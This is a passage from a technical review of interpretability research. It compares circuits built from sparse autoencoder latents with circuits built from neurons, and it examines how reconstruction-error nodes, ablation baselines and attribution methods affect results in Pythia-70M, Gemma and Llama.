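The inflation argument applies to faithfulness tests, where researchers keep the circuit and ablate the rest. In tests that ablate the circuit instead, such as completeness tests, always keeping the error without counting it makes latents look worse. Suppose the aim is to remove 90 percent of the effect in the main example. Ablating 10 neurons is enough, as is ablating three latents and the error. But if the error always stays in place, ablating all four latents still leaves 20 percent of the effect.

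Li and Subramani ran a test of this kind on six tasks. For each task, they built a circuit from the units that ranked in the top 10 percent for at least half the examples. They set those units to zero, left the errors unchanged, and measured how much more accuracy the model lost than when they ablated a random set of the same size. As a share of the original accuracy, the extra loss on four tasks was 0.57 to 0.75 for latents and 0.61 to 1.03 for neurons. On the other two tasks it was near zero for both. Latent circuits had 226 units on average, and neuron circuits had 2,242.

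This looks like a tenfold advantage for latents. A free error can't have produced it, because any useful information left in the error would only make ablating latents less damaging. However, a different counting choice probably explains much of the gap. Most latents are inactive on any given input, so Li and Subramani took the top 10 percent of only the latents with a nonzero score, which numbered about 10,700 to 31,100 per example. For neurons, they took the top 10 percent of all 239,616. This difference in selection alone made the neuron circuit for a single example 8 to 22 times larger. Ablating a few hundred latents still did nearly as much damage as ablating a few thousand neurons, which is notable, but a comparison at equal size would be more informative.

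### The fully ablated baseline

Faithfulness also depends on m(∅), the score with every node ablated. If this baseline differed between the two bases, their faithfulness curves would be on different scales. With mean ablation it doesn't. Writing a bar for the average over a dataset, and averaging both sides of the SAE decomposition, gives

x̄ = f̄₁v₁ + f̄₂v₂ + … + b + ε̄.

Mean-ablating all the neurons at a site replaces x with the left-hand side, which is the same vector as the right-hand side that replaces x when all the latents and the error are mean-ablated. The rest of the model therefore behaves identically in both cases. In the two-dimensional example from earlier, the activations (3, 1) and (1, 2) average to (2, 1.5). The latent's activations, 3 and 2, average to 2.5, and the two errors average to zero, so the right-hand side is also 2.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (2, 1.5).

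The identity holds for any SAE if both bases cover the same sites and average over the same inputs and token positions. Like the conservation identity, it holds for MLP outputs as well as MLP activations. It fails if the baseline sets the error to zero or leaves it in place, instead of setting it to its mean.

Zero ablation breaks the identity because the offset b remains in the SAE basis but not in the neuron basis. Since b is the same for every input, it probably captures some of what the activations have in common. In that case, zero ablation would do less damage in the SAE basis than in the neuron basis. Researchers can fix this by also setting b to zero. Arora and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with zero ablation and still found that MLP activations gave the smallest circuits, so that result doesn't depend on the choice between zero and mean ablation.

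*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes replacing a component with the constant that minimises the ablated model's expected loss. If a researcher chooses the constants for all nodes jointly, the two bases again have the same baseline loss, because the neurons together can form any vector and so can the error node alone. This method could also make the removed-error rule more informative, because with the error set to its least harmful constant, any remaining loss of performance would reflect missing information about the input rather than a badly chosen constant.

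### Recomputed and frozen errors

If the error stays in the circuit, its value during the ablated run still needs a definition. Ablating nodes in early layers changes the activation at a later site from x to x′. Researchers can recompute the error from x′, or freeze it at its value from the original run. If all the latents at the later site stay in place, the site then passes on

recomputed: x̂(x′) + (x′ − x̂(x′)) = x′

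frozen: x̂(x′) + (x − x̂(x)).

The SAE doesn't change what passes through if the error is recomputed, but with a frozen error, the site combines a new reconstruction with an old error. Suppose an upstream ablation changes x from (3, 1) to (1, 2) in the two-dimensional example, and the metric is m = 2x₁ + x₂.

| Version | Vector passed on | m | Change in m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | (3, 1) | 7 | – |
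| Ablated run, error recomputed | (1, 2) | 4 | −3 |
| Ablated run, error frozen | (2.2, 0.4) | 4.8 | −2.2 |

The frozen error preserves 0.8 of the effect that the ablation should have removed. In an agreement task, an ablation might erase the subject's number from the early layers, and a frozen error at a later layer might then restore part of it from the original run. This would raise the latent circuit's faithfulness without any contribution from its latents. Arora and colleagues' definition of a circuit avoids this problem because it fixes the excluded nodes at their means and computes everything else as usual, which implies that the error is recomputed. Li and Subramani freeze the error, but they ablate the circuit itself, so any restored information reduces the damage and makes their latents look less important.

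A frozen error can also exaggerate an effect. Karl Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied TopK SAEs, which keep the k latents with the highest encoder scores and set the rest to zero. A tiny change in x can push one latent out of the top k and bring in another. If both have an activation of about 1 and their directions are perpendicular, the reconstruction jumps by about √2. Since x has barely moved, a recomputed error would change by nearly the opposite amount and cancel most of the jump. A frozen error stays fixed, so the jump reaches the rest of the model.

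These swaps are common. Li tested five pairs of public TopK SAEs on adjacent layers and found that setting one latent to zero changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. The change in the reconstruction from latents entering or leaving the active set had a median length 1.25 to 1.72 times that of the change in the activation itself. For a pair of ReLU SAEs, the ratio was only 0.045, because a ReLU latent's activation rises gradually from zero.

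Li then tested how this affects the model's output on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. He predicted how the latents at layer 4 would respond to an intervention at layer 3, wrote the predicted latents into the model, and kept the reconstruction error frozen. One method assumed that the same latents stayed active, and the other also predicted which would become active or inactive. The second method was much better at predicting the latents but worse at predicting the change in the logit difference. Its predictions of that change were off by 0.285 on average, compared with 0.146 for the first method and 0.237 for predicting no change.

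The problem can build up over several layers. When Li predicted changes across two blocks and passed on only the decoded change in the latents between them, the typical prediction error at the third layer was at least 88 percent of the true change. Passing on the change in the whole activation reduced this to about 5 percent. Recomputing the reconstruction error is therefore safer in faithfulness tests that keep it. But an upstream node's effect can then travel from one error node to the next without passing through any latent, so a circuit may be faithful because of a pathway that nobody has interpreted.

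## Sparse feature circuits and neuron circuits in Pythia-70M

The idea that SAE latents give much smaller circuits than neurons comes largely from one experiment that Marks and colleagues released in 2024, using Pythia-70M, a very small model with six layers. They presented an extended version, which adds the larger Gemma-2-2B, as a talk at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. In both versions, they report a very large advantage for latents but warn that error nodes make the comparison unfair.

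### Design and main result

The SAEs have 64 latents per dimension and leave about 1 to 15 percent of the variance as error. For the four agreement templates, Marks and colleagues took nouns and sentence structures from a 2021 dataset by Finlayson and colleagues. They used only verbs whose singular and plural forms are each a single token in Pythia. They typically used 100 sentence pairs to find a circuit and a separate set to test it.

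They scored every latent and error node with integrated gradients, kept the nodes whose absolute score passed a threshold, and mean-ablated all the others from layer 2 onwards. Lowering the threshold gave progressively larger circuits, and they plotted each circuit's faithfulness against its number of nodes. They followed the same steps for the neuron circuits, using the coordinates of each vector in place of the latents and the error.

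Averaged over the four templates, SAE circuits with fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's performance. Neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes, at least 15 times as many, to recover half of it. In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding numbers were about 500 and 50,000.

The choice of attribution method doesn't seem to explain the gap. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) repeated the Pythia-70M comparison with the same SAEs, but used relevance patching as well as integrated gradients. Relevance patching made the neuron circuits more faithful, but the comparison was still about 100 nodes for feature circuits against about 1,500 for neuron circuits. The exact counts may still depend on the ablation method, since Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) warn that faithfulness scores in general do.

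The average also combines very different sentences. "The parents" has two tokens and "The athlete that the managers like" has six, so the same latent can add more nodes to the second circuit. For agreement across a relative clause, the 86-node circuit that Marks and colleagues examined had a faithfulness of only 0.21. Some of those nodes are in the embeddings and the first two layers, which the test leaves intact, so they can't raise the score. Even so, the harder sentences probably need well over 100 nodes.

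In the small circuit, some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others promote the matching verb form. A third group detects the start or end of the relative clause, which helps the model move the subject's number to the position where it predicts the verb. The circuit for prepositional phrases shares over 85 percent of its latents with this one, so the model seems to handle the two structures similarly.

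### Circuits without the error nodes

The 86 nodes include error nodes. The summary diagram appears to show 69 latents and 17 error nodes, so about a fifth of the circuit has no interpretation of its own. Marks and colleagues labelled an error node by its position in the model or by the group of latents around it, and left it unlabelled if neither was enough to determine a label.

This is also why they say that error nodes "cannot be fairly compared to neurons". Each error node holds 512 numbers, so the 17 error nodes hold 8,704, several times as many as the 1,500 neurons in the main comparison. Those numbers may not all matter for the task, but the node count would be the same if they did.

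Marks and colleagues therefore plotted three versions of the SAE circuits:

| Treatment of the errors | Result |
|---|---|
| All errors can enter the circuit as nodes | Fewer than 100 nodes recover most of the performance |
| Only residual stream errors can enter | Some loss of faithfulness |
| No errors can enter | Severe disruption and a lower maximum, however many latents the circuit has |

The latents' results therefore depend much more on the residual stream errors than on the other two kinds. The amount of variance in the errors doesn't explain this. The next table covers the four layers in the faithfulness test. Its last column shows how much the model's average prediction loss on ordinary text rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations at a single site.

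| Site, layers 2 to 5 | Variance left in the error | Active latents per token | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 10–17% | 132–215 | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP outputs | 1–12% | 88–160 | 0.11–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 4–12% | 61–108 | 0.48–0.58 |

The attention SAE in layer 4 misses 17 percent of the variance, but using its reconstruction raises the loss by only 0.01. The residual stream SAE in layer 2 misses 4 percent but raises the loss by 0.55. This is probably because an attention block adds only one term to the residual stream, so everything already in the stream bypasses the attention SAE, whereas later layers lose whatever a residual stream SAE misses. The test also has four residual stream SAEs in a row, so their errors can build up.

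Marks and colleagues plot the lower maximum but don't state its value, which matters because their main comparison is at half of the model's performance. If latents alone level off below half, no number of them can match the 1,500 neurons. If they level off above half, latents keep their advantage at that point, but neurons still do better at high faithfulness because the full set of neurons always reaches a faithfulness of 1.

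"Sparse Feature Circuits" doesn't specify whether the removed errors were set to zero or to their means. If they were set to zero, some of the disruption to the model from removing them could come from a shift in the average activation rather than from missing information.

Marks and colleagues remarked in 2024 that better SAEs leave less of the effect in error nodes, but they gave no measurements, and the remark does not appear in the ICLR version. If it is right, latents alone should reach higher faithfulness with better SAEs. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B came from a separate, more recent project, but they found that removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted that model too.

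### Ablating latents while the errors stay

The latents did much better than the neurons in the completeness test. Marks and colleagues could eliminate Pythia-70M's performance by ablating only a few nodes from the SAE circuits, even when they left all the errors in place. Doing the same with neurons took hundreds of nodes in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B.

This test ablates the circuit, so leaving the errors in place could only have made the latents look less important. A way of counting errors that favors the latents therefore can't explain the gap.

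However, the test shows that a few latents are necessary for the task, not that they are sufficient. Removing the residual stream errors also did severe damage, so both seem necessary. This may be because the latents carry most of the information about the subject's number while the errors carry other information that later layers need to work normally, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

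The same paper has another comparison that does not count the errors' contribution, and this one uses equal numbers of latents and neurons. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier relied heavily on gender. They ablated the 55 latents, or the 55 neurons, that contributed most to this reliance, and tested the classifier on biographies with all four combinations of gender and profession. Gender accuracy is the share of answers that match the person's gender, so a classifier that ignores gender should score about 50 percent.

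| Pythia-70M classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 neurons ablated | 75.5% | 73.2% |
| 55 latents ablated | 88.5% | 54.3% |

Ablating latents removed nearly all of the reliance on gender, while ablating neurons removed less than half of it. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating 43 latents reduced gender accuracy from 81.9 to 53.7 percent, while ablating 43 neurons slightly increased it, to 84.3 percent. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in detecting gender also help to detect profession. The comparison isn't exactly matched, because they set the latents to zero and the neurons to their means. But it supports the completeness result on a different task, and again reconstruction error can't explain the latents' advantage.

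### Human ratings of latents and neurons

A small circuit is useful only if people can understand its nodes, so Marks and colleagues asked human raters to score the interpretability of latents and neurons from Pythia-70M on a scale from 0 to 100. For each unit, the raters saw the tokens that activated it most, the tokens whose predicted probability changed most when it was ablated, and example texts with its activations highlighted. They wrote a description of the unit before scoring it.

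| Units | Neurons | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Top 30 for agreement across a relative clause | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Top 30 for the profession classifier | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Latents scored 20 points higher than neurons in the random samples and 32 points higher among the units with the largest effect on agreement. Choosing units this way raised the average score for latents but not for neurons.

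The raters came from the online chat group of ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this influenced the scores. They also noticed that raters tended to describe units by topic, such as "text about politics", and to overlook grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. This may have lowered the scores of the agreement latents, many of which respond to grammar.

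The ratings don't cover the error, so they don't depend on how one counts it. The average of 62.3 describes only the most important latents in a circuit. If 17 of the 86 nodes are errors, a person who understood every latent would still not understand about a fifth of the nodes, which could account for more or less than a fifth of the effect.

### Coordinates of output vectors as neurons

In all these results, Marks and colleagues use "neuron" unusually broadly, to mean any coordinate of a model's internal vectors, "not necessarily preceded by a nonlinearity". Their neurons are coordinates of the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, the same vectors that their SAEs decompose.

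Both bases describe the same vectors, so their attribution scores have the same total at each site, and neither can gain an advantage by covering parts of the model that the other leaves out. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of changing coordinates, apart from differences in how the error is treated.

But it also makes small neuron circuits unlikely. Suppose the model represents the subject's number as a single direction in the residual stream, with equal weight on all 512 coordinates, and that the SAE in each layer has a latent with exactly that direction. Four latents, one for each layer in the test, carry the whole signal. To carry half of it, a neuron circuit must keep half of the coordinates in each layer, or 4 × 256 = 1,024 nodes. That is 256 times as many nodes as the latent circuit needs, even though the SAEs represent the signal without any error. Real signals are probably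 less evenly spread, but the example shows that a gap as large as the one in Pythia-70M could arise without any contribution from error nodes.

Sparsity also contributes to the gap. The 12 sites in the test have a combined average of about 1,400 active latents per token position, compared with 6,144 neurons. Most other latents are inactive on any given sentence and have little or no effect, so the SAE circuits draw on a much smaller pool of relevant units. SAEs achieve this sparsity by losing some reconstruction accuracy, and the error nodes contain the part of the activations that the SAEs fail to reconstruct.

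The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few latents matter more for agreement than the same number of output coordinates. It is weaker evidence that latents are enough to explain the behaviour, because the high faithfulness of the latent circuits depends on the residual stream errors. It can't show that latents are better than neurons in general, because it leaves out MLP activations, where the nonlinearity gives each coordinate a distinct role. Arora and colleagues tested MLP activations in a larger model and got circuits about a hundred times smaller than with MLP outputs.

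## MLP activations as a complete neuron basis

Arora and colleagues argue that neurons did badly in earlier comparisons because researchers looked for them at the wrong site and scored them with a weak method. In a paper released in January 2026, revised in June and presented at ICML 2026, they took neurons from the MLP activations instead of the MLP outputs and replaced integrated gradients with relevance patching (RelP). With both changes, neuron circuits in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B were about as small and faithful as SAE circuits.

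The MLP activations form a complete basis, so these neuron circuits have no error nodes, unlike the latent circuits they matched. This makes the comparison the most direct test so far of whether reconstruction error matters to it.

### Why the site matters

A basis is privileged if the architecture makes features more likely to line up with individual coordinates. The MLP's nonlinearity has this effect because applying it in a rotated basis gives a different result. ReLU, for example, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

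Llama has a gated MLP, which computes its activations h from an input x as

h = SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux.

G and U are learned matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. SiLU and the multiplication both act on each coordinate separately, which gives the coordinates of h a special role. The MLP output is y = Wh, where W is the down-projection. No coordinatewise operation acts on y before it is added to the residual stream, so its coordinates have no comparable role.

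If neuron i changes by Δhᵢ, the output changes by Δhᵢ times the i-th column of W, which has 4,096 entries. A signal in one MLP activation can therefore spread over thousands of output coordinates, like the evenly spread signal in the Pythia-70M example. A researcher who looks only at the outputs would conclude that the neuron basis is very inefficient, even though one neuron carried the whole signal.

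SAEs for MLP outputs partly undo this spreading. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes two SAEs for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, each with 262,144 latents, that differ only in their random starting weights. About 4.4 percent of the latents have encoder and decoder directions that both roughly match the output direction of the same neuron (a cosine similarity above 0.5 in absolute value). These latents account for 19 percent of latent activations. They are also much more likely to have a close match in the other SAE (83 percent do, compared with 1.2 percent of the remaining latents). Some of the advantage that latents have over output coordinates may therefore come from recovering the model's own neurons.

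### A shared baseline

MLP activations and MLP outputs are different sites, but their faithfulness scores are on the same scale. Since W is linear, the earlier identity for the fully ablated baseline extends from the outputs to the activations:

ȳ = Wh̄ = f̄₁v₁ + f̄₂v₂ + … + b + ε̄.

The rest of the model receives the same vector whether we mean-ablate all the MLP activations, all the output coordinates, or all the latents together with the error. If we do this in every layer, the empty circuit's score m(∅) is the same in all three bases. The full model's score m(M) is also the same, so any difference between the three faithfulness curves comes from which nodes the circuits contain.

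The three bases also divide the same total attribution score at each layer and token position, provided the method uses one gradient for the whole site, as RelP does. A basis gives smaller circuits if it concentrates this total in fewer nodes.

Ablating attention outputs or the residual stream removes different parts of the computation, so their curves don't share this baseline. The cleanest comparison in the paper is therefore between MLP activations and the SAE latents of MLP outputs.

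### Results with integrated gradients

Arora and colleagues took their SAEs from Llama Scope, a public collection, and chose ones with eight latents for each dimension of the vector. This gives the following candidates:

| Basis | Units per layer | Candidates per token position |
|---|---|---|
| MLP activations | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| MLP outputs | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Latents of MLP outputs | 32,768 | 1,048,576, plus 32 error nodes |

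Each of the 32 error nodes holds 4,096 numbers, so together they hold as many numbers as the entire MLP-output basis. They are therefore a larger part of the circuit than they look from a count of 32 nodes against a million latents, especially since most latents are inactive on any given token.

With integrated gradients, circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs. This closed most of the size gap between neuron and latent circuits, but neuron circuits were still somewhat larger.

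The distribution of scores helps to explain the difference between the two neuron bases. More MLP activations had very large scores, so fewer of them were needed to reach a given effect. The top-scoring activations were also spread more evenly across layers, while the top-scoring output coordinates were heavily concentrated in the last two. A circuit made of those coordinates would probably show how the model produces the verb, but little of the earlier processing of the subject.

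For agreement across a prepositional phrase, such as "The secretaries near the cars", the circuit mostly contained middle-layer neurons that encode the noun's number at the subject and the preposition. At the last noun, just before the verb, it contained late-layer neurons that encode the verb's number.

### How RelP scores a neuron

RelP, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues developed at about the same time as Arora's group, uses the same formula as attribution patching: a change in value times a gradient. The difference is in the backward pass, which treats parts of the nonlinear operations as constants:

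| Operation | What it computes | What RelP holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | Divides a vector by its root-mean-square size | The divisor |
| SiLU | Multiplies z by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on z | That number |
| Attention | Takes a weighted sum of vectors from other tokens | The weights |

The forward pass stays the same, so the model's outputs don't change. With these quantities frozen, each operation in the table is linear. Only the product in the gated MLP is still nonlinear, and it needs a separate correction called the half rule.

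Suppose a neuron's gate value is 2, the value it multiplies is 3, and the frozen SiLU factor is 0.9. The neuron's activation is 0.9 × 2 × 3 = 5.4. Multiplying each input by its gradient gives

gate: 2 × (0.9 × 3) = 5.4

other input: 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 5.4.

The two scores add up to 10.8, twice the activation. The half rule divides both gradients by two, which restores the total to 5.4.

Arora and colleagues prove that this works in general. With SiLU's factor frozen, the MLP's output is a homogeneous function of degree 2, so doubling the input quadruples the output. By Euler's theorem, the products of each input and its gradient sum to twice the output. Halving the gradients makes the sum equal the output, and the linear operations already conserve the total. The scores therefore have the same total at every layer, and RelP needs only one backward pass.

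However, the proof multiplies each gradient by the full value of a node, whereas the main experiments use pairs of inputs and multiply by the difference between the node's two values. Suppose the gate value in the example falls from 2 to 1.9. With the SiLU factor frozen, the activation falls by 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.27, but the half rule gives a score of only 0.135. For small changes, the scores can therefore halve each time an effect passes through a later MLP, so paired RelP may underrate early neurons that act mainly through later ones. The equality between the three bases at a single site still holds, because only the linear down-projection separates them.

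The faithfulness test ablates nodes in the original model, so a misleading score can make RelP choose a worse circuit but can't make that circuit look more faithful. RelP can also be much more accurate than attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on the names task in GPT-2 Large. For whole MLP output vectors, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs.

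### Results with RelP

With RelP, about 200 MLP activations gave near-perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness in Llama, averaged over the four templates. RelP also improved the circuits made of MLP outputs and residual stream coordinates. It slightly improved the SAE circuits for MLP outputs but not those for the residual stream.

So neurons gained more than latents from the change of method, which closed the remaining gap. In Pythia-70M, where the neurons were output coordinates, RelP alone did not close the large gap. Both changes seem necessary, and the 100-fold reduction suggests that the site matters more than the method.

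Arora and colleagues also scored nodes without paired sentences, using zero as the comparison value for every node, because sentences outside templates often have no natural counterpart. MLP activations still needed considerably smaller circuits than the other bases, and RelP again did better than integrated gradients.

They then repeated the paired comparison in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using SAEs from another public collection. In the 2B model, MLP activations again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP outputs did. In both models, MLP activations performed similarly to latents. The result therefore doesn't depend on one model or one set of SAEs.

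For Gemma-2-2B, SAE width made little difference to circuit size in tests with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents per layer. Wider SAEs usually leave a smaller reconstruction error, so if the error accounted for most of the latent circuits' performance, we might expect wider SAEs to give noticeably different results. But the similar circuit sizes are weak evidence against this, because wider SAEs also tend to split one latent into several, which could cancel out any benefit from a smaller error.

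### How much the error nodes could matter

The latent circuits follow the one-node rule, but Arora and colleagues don't report how many error nodes the circuits include or what happens without them. Marks's group and Rezaei Jafari's group both tested circuits without error nodes in Pythia-70M.

We can at least work out how many error nodes could have entered. The two sentences in a pair are identical up to the noun that changes, and attention in these models only looks backwards. Every activation before that noun is therefore the same in both runs and has a score of zero. Assuming that each word is one token, this leaves the following maximum for each template:

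| Template | Positions from the changed noun onwards | Maximum error nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 32 |
| Within a relative clause | 1 | 32 |
| Across a relative clause | 5 | 160 |
| Across a prepositional phrase | 4 | 128 |

The average is 88, so errors could make up anywhere from none to almost half of a 200-node latent circuit.

This uncertainty doesn't weaken the claim that neurons are as sparse as latents. The one-node rule favours latents, and the neurons had no combined node of their own. Under a stricter rule, the neuron circuits would stay the same, while the latent circuits would probably get larger or less faithful, though they could improve if some of the error nodes suppress the right answer. The neurons matched the latents even under the one-node rule, so for this task at the MLP, latents have no clear advantage that the error could be inflating.

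But we can't conclude that neurons are better than latents, because the comparison takes them from different sites and includes no SAE trained on the MLP activations. Such an SAE could start from the privileged basis and might find still smaller circuits, though it would have its own reconstruction error across 14,336 activations per layer and token position. We therefore know that moving to the MLP activations helps neurons, but not whether it would help latents as much.

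How much the reconstruction error matters also depends on where the SAEs are placed. In Pythia-70M, the residual stream errors mattered most. If the same is true of Llama, the error matters less in a comparison of neurons with MLP output latents than it would in a circuit that covers the whole model.

### What a complete basis leaves out

The MLP activations determine everything that the MLPs write to the residual stream, but not what the attention blocks write. The faithfulness formula subtracts m(∅), which already includes whatever the attention blocks can contribute on their own. A faithfulness of 1 therefore means that the circuit restores what the MLPs contributed to the score, given that the attention blocks are intact.

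This limit applies equally to the latents of MLP outputs, so it doesn't bias the comparison between neurons and latents. But it means that 200 neurons don't fully explain subject-verb agreement in Llama. A full explanation would also have to cover how attention moves the subject's number to the verb, and attention outputs have no obvious privileged basis in which to describe this.

The node count alone makes the mechanism look much simpler than it is, because the connections between neurons also add a lot of detail. Arora and colleagues scored up to 500,000 edges per example among the 1,000 top-scoring neurons, and needed about 100,000 of them to reach 80 percent faithfulness.

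A complete basis can also leave much of a circuit unexplained. In one case study, researchers asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They kept every neuron that received at least 0.5 percent of the total attribution, except for 12 that were active on every task, which they excluded by hand. From the resulting circuit of 257 neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's answer. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group led the model to name the capital of another state.

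These results show that some neurons have a clear role, but 234 of the 257 are not in any group. A neuron circuit can therefore have an unexplained part even though it has no reconstruction error. An SAE puts what it fails to capture into an error vector, while the unexplained part of a neuron circuit is spread over many separate neurons. Some of those neurons may well be interpretable, and each is at least a single number that a researcher can study.

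Individual neurons can still be polysemantic. The highest-scoring neuron in the prepositional-phrase circuit activates positively on the English word "it" and negatively on various Russian nouns and pronouns. In the human ratings from Pythia-70M, latents scored well above neurons, but those neurons were output coordinates, so the ratings don't show how common polysemanticity is among MLP activations. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

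### Do the same units appear for every input?

Averaging scores over a template identifies units that matter for one kind of sentence. In a study first released in May 2026, Li and Subramani asked whether the same units recur across more varied examples. Their task circuits contain the units that appear in the circuits of at least half of 1,000 examples. They measured reuse, the average share of a single example's circuit that the task circuit covers.

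Across five models and six tasks, median reuse was about 4 percent for MLP activations, compared with 78 to 89 percent for whole attention heads and MLP blocks, depending on the attribution method. However, circuits made of these larger units weren't specific to their tasks, since ablating another task's circuit often did nearly as much damage as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were much more specific. Small units therefore seem to separate tasks better but vary more between examples.

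In Gemma-2-2B, they ran the same tests on the latents of residual stream SAEs:

| Measure | MLP activations | Latents |
|---|---|---|
| Average reuse, all tasks | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Reuse on addition | 4% | 41% |
| Specificity gap | 29.7% | 28.3% |

The specificity gap is the extra accuracy, as a percentage of its original accuracy, that the model loses when researchers ablate the task's own circuit instead of another task's. Neurons and latents had almost equal specificity gaps. Latents had higher reuse, but most of the difference came from addition. Excluding addition, average reuse was about 10 percent for neurons and 13 percent for latents.

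Much of the tenfold difference in circuit size in this study probably comes from the different ways of selecting neurons and latents, so it doesn't contradict the claim that neuron circuits are as small as latent circuits. The ratio also depends on the cutoff, rising from 8 when Li and Subramani kept the top 1 percent of units to 19 when they kept the top 30 percent. Unlike the Llama comparison, theirs didn't measure the size of the smallest circuit in each basis that reaches a given faithfulness. Their results support the view that neurons and latents behave similarly, but don't show which basis gives smaller circuits.

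### Why small, faithful circuits can still mislead

The same study also raises a problem for comparisons that rank bases by circuit size and faithfulness, because a good score doesn't show that a circuit is the one set of neurons responsible for a task. Li and Subramani built neuron circuits with both RelP and a form of integrated gradients. On average, the two circuits for a task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.16, which means two circuits of equal size would share only about 28 percent of their neurons. Yet compared with ablating a random set, ablating the RelP circuit removed an extra 0.50 of the original accuracy, and ablating the integrated gradients circuit removed an extra 0.49.

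A circuit can even get perfect scores while missing important nodes, if the effects of the nodes it leaves out cancel. Suppose five nodes have effects of 6, 4, 3, −2 and −1, which add up to 10. A circuit with only the two largest has an effect of 10, so its faithfulness is 1. The other three add up to 0, so its completeness is 0. Both scores are ideal, even though the circuit leaves out a node with an effect of 3. Effects can cancel like this in many ways when a model has hundreds of thousands of candidate nodes per token position.

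Normalisation can also hide missing nodes. Before a transformer computes its output, it divides the final residual stream vector by its size. Suppose the full model contributes 2 units towards the correct verb in a vector of size 10, which normalises to 0.2. If ablation reduces the contribution to 1 and the vector's size to 5, the normalised value is still 0.2. The circuit appears fully faithful even though it provides only half the original contribution.

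These problems affect both neurons and latents, but the Llama experiment is partly protected against them. RelP chooses nodes by their attribution scores instead of searching for the set with the best faithfulness, so it is less likely to exploit such accidents. The test pairs were also separate from the pairs used to find the circuits. However, both sets came from the same templates, so the experiment can't show whether a circuit works on other kinds of sentences.

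A stronger test would ablate random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead of all of them at once. In the five-node example, ablating only the nodes with effects of −2 and −1 would raise the total from 10 to 13, showing that they matter. Researchers could also hold the normalisation at its value from the original run. In an SAE circuit, the random subsets would have to include the error nodes, because an error node outside the circuit can cancel the effect of missing latents just as another latent can.

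## Error nodes in attribution graphs built from transcoders

Arora and colleagues traced how Llama names the capital of the state containing Dallas, repeating a case study that Anthropic researchers had done with transcoders. A transcoder leaves an error just as an SAE does, but the graphs built from transcoders include scores for how much of the output traces back to that error. The Anthropic researchers also compared transcoders with neurons, and in that comparison the neurons had an error too.

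### Predicting what an MLP computes

An SAE tries to reproduce the vector it reads, while a transcoder reads an MLP's input x and tries to predict its output y. Otherwise the two work alike:

SAE on MLP outputs: f = encode(y), ŷ = Df + b

Transcoder: f = encode(x), ŷ = Df + b

The error is y − ŷ in both cases. The SAE's error is the part of y that its latents don't reconstruct. The transcoder's error also includes anything the MLP computes from x that one layer of sparse latents can't compute.

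Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, point out that no single transcoder latent can detect that two digits add up to 5. Before its nonlinearity, a latent's value is one term for the first digit plus one term for the second. Its values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If it is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. An SAE latent that reads the MLP's output doesn't have this problem, because the MLP may already have computed the sum. The transcoder has to combine several narrower latents, and whatever they miss goes into the error.

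Transcoders make circuits easier to trace. Their latents read from the residual stream before the MLP and write to it afterwards, so they replace the MLP's nonlinear computation instead of representing its output.

Ameisen and colleagues mainly use cross-layer transcoders. In these, the latents of one layer help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

ŷ(layer 3) = D(1→3) f(layer 1) + D(2→3) f(layer 2) + D(3→3) f(layer 3)

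"Circuit Tracing" (Ameisen et al., 2025) describes cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest one for the research model has 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 percent. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7 percent.

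When the research model ran on the transcoder's predictions alone, without error terms, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 percent of test prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, which the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. Even so, a model without its error terms often behaves differently from the original, partly because errors in one layer change the inputs to the next.

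### Matching the model on one prompt

To stay closer to the original model, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt. They run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns, normalisation divisors and MLP outputs. They then replace the MLPs with the transcoder, fix the attention patterns and divisors at their recorded values, and add the error y − ŷ back as a constant at every layer and token position.

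The resulting model has exactly the same activations and output as the original model on that prompt because the error nodes account for whatever the transcoders fail to capture (survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, 2026). The match holds only for that prompt because the error terms are specific to the input (*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, 2026).

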